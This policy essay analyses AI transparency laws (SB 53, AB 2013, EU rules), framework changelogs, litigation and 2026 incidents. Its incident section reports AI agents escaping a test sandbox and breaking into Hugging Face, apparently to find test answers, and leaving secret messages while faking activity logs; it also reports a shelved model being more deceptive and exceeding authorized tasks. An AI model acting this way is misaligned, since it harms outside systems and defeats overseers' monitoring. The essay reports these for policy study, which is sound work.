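SB 53 requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks within 30 days of making them, and the EU Code of Practice asks for a changelog of how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that both rules require the wrong thing, because a reader who wants to hold a developer to its promises needs a list of what changed, not an explanation of why. A developer could satisfy either rule by writing "We updated our thresholds to reflect new research" without revealing whether a dangerous model is now easier to release.

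Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, and was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI, loss of control over AI, protection of model weights, and incident response. Anthropic also keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy that can go beyond the law or differ from it.

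When it published the compliance framework, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 ensures safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". The framework itself promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update, which is more than SB 53 requires. By July 2026 the changelog had three entries after the original version:

- **March 2026.** Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments".
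- **June 2026.** It changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical or biological weapons, the latter "to better track the threat model of concern".
- **July 2026.** It changed the threshold for automated AI research again, to match the Responsible Scaling Policy.

In each changelog entry, Anthropic says what it revised and usually why, but never whether a threshold went up or down. When Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had removed all three earlier versions from the site that hosts the framework, so readers without a saved copy could not check by comparing versions.

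The withdrawn versions could also matter for the voluntary policy. Anthropic dropped some commitments on security audits in version 3.0 of that policy, and Zhu found their nearest surviving counterpart in the compliance framework. Anthropic did not connect the two when it explained the revision. The later wording is also less specific, because it promises that outsiders will regularly review security controls but not that the testers will be renowned experts.

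Anthropic wrote a more useful entry elsewhere, in the change log for its safety roadmap. The entry includes both the old and the new rule for updating Claude's public constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had planned to update the public text within 90 days of relevant internal changes, and now says it will do so within 90 days of deploying a model trained on those changes. Anthropic called this a clarification. Readers can see that the commitment became firmer but that the 90 days may start later, and can judge whether "clarification" is accurate.

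A redline would take almost no effort, because a word processor can produce one from two files. But a developer could bury one important change among fifty trivial ones, so Zhu proposes that developers list each material change and its direction in a form that readers can check against the text. The EU's AI Office could start checking without a new rule, because it already receives every update from the Code's signatories and could compare the versions itself.

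### Templates, laws or incentives

Consumer templates have very little to do with these faults. Anthropic published its first framework in 2023, before California passed AB 2013 or SB 53, and many other companies modeled theirs on it. No training-data summary has a field for pausing development. A template can even make revisions easier to follow. METR's example framework, which draws on frontier rules and industry practice, gained a changelog section in November 2025.

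The frontier laws deserve more of the blame because they leave the problems in place, though they can't have caused the low scores in the 2025 assessment, which came before SB 53 took effect. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, criticizes SB 53 for providing "no systematic way to verify compliance". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law secures only "disclosure of intent".

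The duty to justify changes doesn't seem to have helped either. On the strict reading, 60% of material changes were silent in the three revisions Zhu traced from before 2026, compared with 67% in the five from after SB 53 took effect. Eight revisions are too few to conclude that the law made things worse.

SB 53 may also encourage companies to keep their strongest promises out of the compliance framework the law covers. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's voluntary policy because they considered it more comprehensive than its compliance framework. You'd expect this difference if a company can be fined for breaking its compliance framework but mostly risks embarrassment for breaking its voluntary policy. The difference could also arise if a company wrote its compliance framework in a hurry before a deadline.

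Company incentives best explain why developers weakened their commitments, since they did so both before and after the law, and whether they published long essays, short lists or nothing. Several frameworks also let a company relax its safeguards if its rivals do. Anthropic's earlier policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protections, and Google DeepMind added a similar consideration in 2025. If each company measures its risk against the others, one company weakening its safeguards can lower the standard for all of them.

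Zhu considers a more innocent explanation, that the people who write a changelog describe the changes they meant to make and may not notice every commitment that changed as a result. This probably explains many of the silent changes, but not why developers are vaguer about loosening a rule than about tightening one. A wish to look good does explain that difference. Zhu doesn't infer any intent to deceive, and the writers may just be more eager to describe the changes they are proud of.

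### Why frameworks need to stay revisable

Developers have good reasons to change their frameworks. In his message vetoing SB 1047, quoted by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, Newsom wrote that regulation must "keep pace with the technology itself". A test that was hard for models in 2024 may be useless now. A company that couldn't drop it would waste time on it, and a company that expected to be bound by every commitment permanently would promise very little.

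Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best test of this defence, because it dropped the company's commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic argued that pausing on its own would let less careful developers take the lead. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, were unhappy with the change at first but came to view it more favorably. They point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, since admitting it would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. They think it is better for the company to be honest about what it will do than to leave a promise in the policy that it won't follow.

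Anthropic also kept its existing protections and added regular risk reports that cover some internal models. Williams and Freund still worry that the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that other developers will copy the retreat without adding the reports.

I find their case for revision persuasive, but it only justifies revising openly, with every change on the list. Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its pause commitment, so readers could argue about it. They had no such chance with the smaller commitments that disappeared in the same rewrite. Meta's release rule shows that a company can substantially weaken a promise and still describe the change in one line.

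If companies must publicly list every promise they loosen, cautious ones may prefer to make vaguer promises that never need loosening. Regulators could limit this by also setting minimum contents for frameworks. New York's office may be able to use its rulemaking power to try both requirements from 2027.

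## How courts and regulators have handled the duties

If New York's office prescribes what a safety framework must contain, a developer could sue, because the First Amendment limits what a state can force a company to say. xAI is already suing California on these grounds over AB 2013, the training-data law. That case concerns a consumer duty, but the ruling could also determine how much frontier laws may require.

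### When a state may make a company speak

The First Amendment restricts laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them, and it protects companies too. Courts still allow many disclosure laws, such as those on food labels, because they are more lenient about commercial speech, which roughly means speech about buying and selling. How good a reason the state needs depends on the kind of statement it requires:

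| Test | When courts apply it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial statements about a product or service | The rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome |
| *Central Hudson*, also called intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
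| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | The rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it |

*Zauderer* was a 1985 Supreme Court case about an Ohio lawyer whose advertisement didn't tell clients that they might owe costs if they lost. States usually win under the *Zauderer* test and usually lose under strict scrutiny, so much of the argument is about which test applies.

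California lost that argument in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A 2022 state law made large social media companies report twice a year on how they moderated content, including whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional. The court applied strict scrutiny because a company that defines hate speech is taking a position in a political dispute, which goes well beyond describing its product. It suggested that companies could instead disclose whether they moderated a category, or publish samples of removed posts without explaining them. California settled in 2025 and agreed not to enforce the requirement.

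The suggestion about samples is useful for frontier laws because the random samples in the EU model report are hard to replace with boilerplate. By the suggestion's reasoning, they would also be easier to defend in an American court than a required explanation.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI filed its lawsuit on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It made three constitutional claims. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, analyzes the ones about trade secrets and speech.

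xAI's trade-secret claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. The Supreme Court has recognized that trade secrets can be property. Whether a law takes them depends partly on whether the owner could reasonably expect to keep them secret, and AB 2013 covers systems released since January 2022, when developers did not yet know they would have to describe their training data. Sokhansanj thinks this could help xAI, but only if the law requires developers to disclose something secret.

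xAI argues that AB 2013 compels speech by making it describe how it builds Grok. It asks for strict scrutiny and wants courts to apply *Zauderer* only to misleading advertisements or to speech that proposes a sale. xAI also argues that the subject is controversial because concerns about AI bias partly motivated the law. But AB 2013 doesn't require developers to report on bias, as Sokhansanj points out.

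The remaining claim is that the law is too vague. AB 2013 doesn't specify how detailed a "high-level summary" must be, so a company can't be sure what complies. This is hard to reconcile with the trade-secret claim, because a developer that can comply with a few general sentences, as OpenAI apparently thinks it can, doesn't have to disclose much.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training-transparency law on March 4, 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), Bernal faulted xAI for "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* explains that xAI hadn't shown it had unique datasets or processes that disclosure would destroy, and that it could seek compensation later if the state took its property.

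Legal commentators disagree about which speech test Bernal used. Loring (2026), in *When Courts Become the Regulator*, describes it as the lenient *Zauderer* test. But in the part of the order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, Bernal chose *Central Hudson*, which is harder for the state to satisfy. Bernal thought AB 2013 probably met this stricter test, because it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use information about training data to evaluate xAI's models.

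Bernal's reasoning set a low bar because it required only that some consumers could compare datasets. The research on disclosure suggests that few would. The refusal to grant an injunction also wasn't a final ruling. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes Bernal as seeing "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, which is less than the likelihood xAI needed for an injunction.

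xAI, now called SpaceXAI, appealed that month, and Bernal paused the original case. The Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The judges are deciding only whether to suspend the law while the lawsuit continues, so AB 2013 stays in force for now.

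xAI told the appeals court that even a partial summary of its data sources could show rivals what data to collect. California's attorney general called the disclosures "classic commercial speech" that helps people choose between models, as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speech against government control, filed a brief supporting California. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues for relaxed review of laws that promote accurate information about commercial products.

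*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argues that AB 2013 matters for catastrophic risk. It contends that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against weapons misuse, and that without data transparency, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done so. Outsiders mostly can't tell under AB 2013 either, because a developer can probably comply by giving a general answer about cleaning data.

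Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI in this consumer case could undermine frontier laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. A win on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do them less damage. Even if California wins under intermediate scrutiny, companies would have a stronger basis for challenging other disclosure laws than if the court applied *Zauderer*. Supporters of the law quoted by Transformer expect xAI to lose, but close to 30 groups and individuals signed one brief opposing xAI because a loss for California would have such wide consequences.

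### Is SB 53 safer or more exposed?

Nine days before the xAI argument, the Ninth Circuit decided a case about climate disclosures that probably says more about SB 53. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, business groups challenged two California laws that Newsom signed in 2023, the first of their kind in the US according to Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*. The court treated their requirements differently:

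| Required disclosure | Test | Preliminary result |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from the company's own operations and the energy it buys | Intermediate scrutiny | Likely constitutional |
| Emissions by suppliers, customers and others outside its control | Strict scrutiny | Likely unconstitutional |
| Climate-related financial risks and how the company responds to them | Strict scrutiny | Likely unconstitutional |

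WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court saw a company's own emissions as factual information that investors use, much like a product warning. A climate-risk report is different because the company has to make predictions, which Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) says include future laws, lawsuits and damage to reputation. The company also has to judge how climate change should affect its strategy, which the court considered a value-laden opinion on a contested subject.

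AB 2013 looks fairly safe by this standard, since it mostly requires facts about data the developer has already used. SB 53 requires a mix of facts and judgments. A model's release date, its score on a test of hacking ability, and the name of the outside group that ran the test are all facts. Whether the score means that the model poses a catastrophic risk is partly a prediction. The framework is further from pure fact, because a developer has to describe how it decides which capabilities are too dangerous, and people disagree about that much as they disagree about climate policy.

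A developer could also use the climate ruling to turn one of the best arguments for SB 53 against it. Under strict scrutiny, a state has to explain why something less restrictive wouldn't work, and the court thought California could encourage voluntary climate disclosure or regulate emissions directly. SB 53's supporters called its requirements minimal because the major companies already published frameworks, and a developer could cite those frameworks as proof that voluntary disclosure works. It might even argue that California should have regulated dangerous models directly, although Newsom vetoed a bill that would have done so.

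California would have good answers. SB 53 concerns the developer's own product and procedures and doesn't prescribe conclusions, so a developer can report that it found little risk. The state's interest in preventing mass casualties is also stronger than its interest in informing investors, and the legislature recorded that voluntary disclosure was inconsistent. A judge might treat a risk assessment as technical information that customers need, closer to a crash test result than to an opinion about climate policy.

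The redaction right, which Sokhansanj calls "a safety valve", helps protect SB 53 against a trade-secret claim, as does the requirement that the state keep trade secrets out of its own public reports. The right does little against a speech claim, because being able to hide its methods doesn't help a developer that objects to assessing a risk in public. SB 53 is therefore probably safer than AB 2013 on trade secrets but more exposed on speech. No court appears to have applied the climate ruling to SB 53 yet, and the ruling may not last, since the losing parties can ask for further review.

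If the ruling lasts, lawmakers will have a legal reason to ask for results, samples and counts instead of open-ended discussions of risk. Asking for these would also make box-ticking harder. But US lawmakers would find it much harder to require a justification for accepting a model's risks, which the EU model report must contain, even though an expert might learn more from that justification than from any score.

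Evidence that disclosure works may also matter in court. The judges credited studies showing that mandatory reporting cut companies' own emissions by about 7% to 8%. Nobody has comparable figures for AB 2013 or SB 53, so a court that wanted proof that these laws work would find very little.

### Penalties and enforcement so far

The laws give officials very different powers:

| | AB 2013 | SB 53 | EU rules on general-purpose models |
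|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Probably the attorney general, under the state's Unfair Competition Law | Attorney general only | AI Office |
| Largest penalty | None of its own; up to $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force since | January 2026 | January 2026 | August 2025, with powers to fine from August 2026 |

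Anthropic's annualized revenue was reportedly close to $20 billion in early 2026. On that figure, an EU fine could reach about $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The AI Office can also demand access to models and restrict them from the market (Borak, 2026, *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*), which may worry a developer more than the fine.

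Neither AB 2013 nor SB 53 gives people a right to sue over a breach. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost liability provisions after tech industry lobbying. If the attorney general decides not to act, a member of the public can do little except complain.

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have announced a fine or lawsuit under AB 2013, SB 53 or the EU's rules for model developers, though officials often investigate without saying so. Sokhansanj reported in January that California's attorney general had not issued guidance on AB 2013 or started enforcing it. In late November, Popular AI still described enforcement as something a developer could face.

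Regulators appear to be preparing to enforce the duties. Legislative committees expected AB 2013 to cost the state nothing, but Popular AI found that the state's Department of Justice has since requested money to monitor and enforce it. The attorney general has also started an AI accountability program, according to Loring. In Europe, Borak expects the AI Office to begin with issues that affect every provider, such as safety and security, so it may not address thin training-data summaries until later.

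Officials have moved faster under other laws. California's attorney general is investigating xAI over nonconsensual sexual images, Loring notes. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). Investigators of a specific injury have a victim and usually some records to start from, while those enforcing a disclosure law have to work out what a company left out.

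### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first serious allegation that a developer broke its own framework under SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and classified it as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, links that level to particular safeguards, including some meant to contain misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend.

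The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. Gallagher describes the group's case, which relies on OpenAI's safety report, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. OpenAI wrote in the report's introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

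OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only if a model also showed long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to pursue a goal over a long period without human help. But it acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.

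No court or regulator has publicly decided who was right, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have paid a penalty. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle this kind of dispute before a company releases a model.

If the Preparedness Framework is the one OpenAI relies on for SB 53, the dispute would raise two questions under that law. The first is whether OpenAI misled anyone about its compliance. OpenAI could point to page 29, where it disclosed the problem, and to the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. The second is whether OpenAI did what its framework required, and disclosure is no defense to that. A court would have to interpret the framework. It might read an unclear sentence against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts, or it might refuse to penalize the company for breaking an unclear rule.

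Gallagher describes two more disputes that show how much depends on a promise's wording. Google's framework commits the company to running new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model applied, then added that it had run further tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Midas Project suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on that model from the start.

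xAI made a much more specific promise in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect. It would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. Readers needed no inside information to see the conflict, because xAI had published a number. A company that wants to avoid such trouble can publish fewer numbers.

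### What happened with privacy policies

Privacy policies began as voluntary promises and became enforceable. In the 1990s no general US law required websites to have a privacy policy, but many posted one to reassure customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, began to treat breaking those promises as deception. In 1998 it accused the web host GeoCities of misleading users about what it did with their personal information, and GeoCities settled. A 2003 California law then required commercial websites to post a privacy policy and follow it. SB 53 similarly requires large AI developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, which they also wrote before they had to.

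Penalties for privacy violations eventually became large. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier settlement with the FTC about its privacy promises. The FTC needed that settlement before it could seek a penalty, because it generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. California can seek a penalty the first time a developer breaches its own framework, but the amount is much smaller.

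Companies also learned to write cautious policies because their promises could be enforced. Many privacy policies reserve such broad rights to use people's data that the company would have trouble violating its own policy. The Midas Project accuses Anthropic of something similar, saying its compliance framework for SB 53 defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. After the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to make its framework vaguer and leave out anything resembling page 29.

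The FTC could enforce privacy promises that no statute required, because general consumer law bans deceptive claims. The same reasoning might cover a voluntary safety policy that a company keeps separate from its SB 53 framework, especially if the company advertises the policy to customers. Consumer law could then apply to promises that the frontier law doesn't cover. An enforcer would still have to show that the promise mattered to the people who bought the product, and breaches of a safety framework are much harder for outsiders to detect than a leaked customer database.

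### A federal standard that could replace state rules

President Trump's December 2025 executive order on AI created a task force to sue states and directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. An executive order can't override those laws by itself. The commission would need authority from Congress, and it is doubtful that a statute about communications networks gives it power over how developers document their models.

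xAI sued in April 2026 to block Colorado's AI Act, a consumer law that mainly concerns discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Faegre Drinker reports that the Justice Department is also challenging the law.

Federal proposals differ on what should replace state AI laws. The White House recommendations of March 20, 2026 called for overriding those laws but, according to Gallagher, proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent verification. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that a bipartisan House draft released in June would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, while barring states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".

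That phrase would probably divide the consumer duties. Chatbot notices might survive because they concern how companies use a model, while AB 2013 could fall along with SB 53 because it concerns how developers build one. The federal version would partly preserve the frontier duties, but no federal rule would obviously replace AB 2013's training-data summary.

No federal disclosure standard had displaced the state laws as of December 2026. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed several more bills in 2026 on chatbots and independent audits. A developer planning a release in early 2027 therefore still has to prepare for the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

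## Whether the documents mattered in actual incidents

Three events in 2026 offer some evidence of how much disclosure helps when something goes wrong. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. An outside evaluator concluded that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up its research. OpenAI also shelved a model that did badly in safety tests. For each event, the relevant questions are whether a published document had covered the hazard, whether a field borrowed from a consumer form would have captured it, and what an outside check added.

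### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of its models' hacking ability with their usual safeguards switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

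SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The California Legislature defined four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident | How the break-in compares |
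|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, that results in death or injury | No known theft of weights and no known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | No known harm on that scale |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

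A break-in that hurts nobody and causes limited damage can qualify only as the fourth kind. The law excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, which is narrower than KQED's report that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. If that was deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring, the exclusion might not apply. Whether the incident qualified would then depend on whether the behavior demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the statute doesn't define how much higher the risk must be.

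In the quoted remark, Snow doesn't identify which condition was missing. Snow also spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings in late August, so less information about deception was public at the time.

Reporting the incident to the state would have given officials an account they could question, but it wouldn't have made the incident public, because SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests. New York's original RAISE Act might have required a report. Winshell quotes the act's test as "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which the Senate sponsor's spokesman said could include events that hadn't yet led to harm.

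California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that lawmakers hadn't meant SB 53 to require AI companies to report all their cybersecurity incidents. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom said the law was designed to be updated as threats change. But Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it.

Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED in July that it was still strong, though unfinished. By September he was telling Mission Local that SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered the incident. The bill's supporters also argue that its mandatory audits could have led companies to take more precautions. Nobody can check this, and an annual audit could easily have missed a problem that developed over a few weeks.

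Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI itself disclosed its models' role and then asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. That change would address the test-environment problem, but if the amendment kept the injury requirement, the law would still not cover a similar break-in unless the fourth definition also changed.

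California sued OpenAI over the hack on November 16 (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta accused OpenAI of making agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026), although another state office considered the event too minor to report. Published documents could still matter as evidence, for instance if OpenAI had promised controls that it didn't use.

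#### What the documents covered

The people writing rules and frameworks already knew about this hazard. SB 53 requires a framework to address risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight. The February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was also about when OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against misalignment. The public therefore had some warning about this type of risk before the break-in, but nothing that would have led Hugging Face to expect an attack.

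METR had also studied related weaknesses at Anthropic. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) concludes that current models would find it very hard to get past Anthropic's monitoring, although a METR researcher had done so. The report also lists a pre-release METR evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside testing of a model doesn't guarantee that the developer will contain it during a different test.

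Consumer disclosure forms would not have helped. Even a perfect training-data summary for GPT-5.6 Sol would not have made Hugging Face better prepared, and a chatbot notice only reaches someone who is talking to the model. A model card's "intended uses" field is slightly more relevant, but it describes how customers should use a model, and no customer was using these models when they escaped.

The investigation by METR and Redwood revealed much more, including that around 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI limited the investigators to an 18-day period, from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far its security had failed, or how well it responded. They could therefore explain what the agents did but not whether OpenAI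 should have stopped them sooner, which matters more for judging whether the company followed its framework.

OpenAI's disclosures may also have made other companies' incidents easier to compare. Anthropic and Meta have since reported that their own models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. In September, Reuters tied OpenAI to an earlier incident in which agents hijacked a German website. SB 53 didn't cover these incidents either, according to Mission Local, so nobody can use the law's incident reports to estimate how often such events happen.

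### Anthropic's estimate of its own speed

Anthropic's case is almost the reverse of OpenAI's, because Anthropic had published a long document about the hazard and the dispute was over one of the document's conclusions. The company's August 2026 risk report has a section on automated research, the possibility that AI speeds up AI development so much that safety work can't keep up. If models improve twice as fast, a risk assessment goes out of date about twice as fast.

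Anthropic's voluntary safety policy has a threshold for this. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, the company meets it when two things are true:

1. It observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
2. AI doing the research could plausibly account for the increase, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

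In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered it more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

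METR read both versions and calculated from figures in the private one that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. Anthropic's public statement may have been literally consistent with its best guess, but it left readers with the impression that the company was safely below the threshold.

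METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but disagreed about the warning threshold, which it said the company had plausibly already crossed. Anthropic's report therefore wasn't wrong about the overall danger, and its statement about the threshold would be hard to call a breach of SB 53's ban on misleading claims about catastrophic risk.

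METR's separate study of the acceleration found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the uncertainty:

| Estimate | Increase over the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |
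| Anthropic's internal capability index | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index under other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The analysis with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the increase. Readers can disagree about whether this crosses a threshold of two, but they can see why it's a close call, which they couldn't see from the August wording.

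#### The redacted evidence

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning, though. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That concern is reasonable, because publishing methods for speeding up AI research could worsen the risk METR was studying. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping those methods from its rivals, and an outsider can't tell how much each reason influenced a particular deletion.

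The terms of the review made this less damaging than an ordinary redaction. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. The public still has to trust someone else's judgment, but it can now rely on METR's as well as Anthropic's.

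Earlier reviews had different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. The reviewers could test the report's argument, but not whether the underlying data supported it.

A review can also lead a company to change a document. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then issued an updated review, expecting Anthropic to revise the public report similarly. This supports the earlier prediction that expert readers would get documents corrected, though these experts had access that most readers lack.

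The November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Reusing a form wouldn't have saved much of this effort, since the hard part was understanding internal data that had several plausible interpretations.

No consumer disclosure field would have captured the problem either, because training-data summaries and model cards describe a product, not the speed of the company's research. A model card could be complete and accurate without mentioning how soon the next model will arrive.

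Anthropic changed its position soon afterward. In early November, it stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On November 10, it amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold, based on expected progress rather than observations of current models. METR's findings may have contributed to the change, but the timing doesn't prove it. Securities law also gave the company a reason to be careful about what it told investors.

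### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported on September 28 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorized target in a new test, so a published comparison of the two models would have been useful.

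Most disclosure duties don't begin until release. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving outsiders a model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count. OpenAI could therefore have sent GPT-6.1 Astra to several testing groups without having to publish a report.

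| Disclosure | Would it cover a model that the developer never releases? |
|---|---|
| SB 53 transparency report | No |
| AB 2013 training-data summary | No |
| EU training-data summary and model report | No, if the model never reaches the EU market |
| SB 53 safety framework | Yes, but it needn't mention the model by name |
| SB 53 summary of internal-use risk | Only if the developer assesses catastrophic risk from using it internally, and the summary is confidential |
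| SB 53 critical safety incident report | Only if an incident meets the definition |

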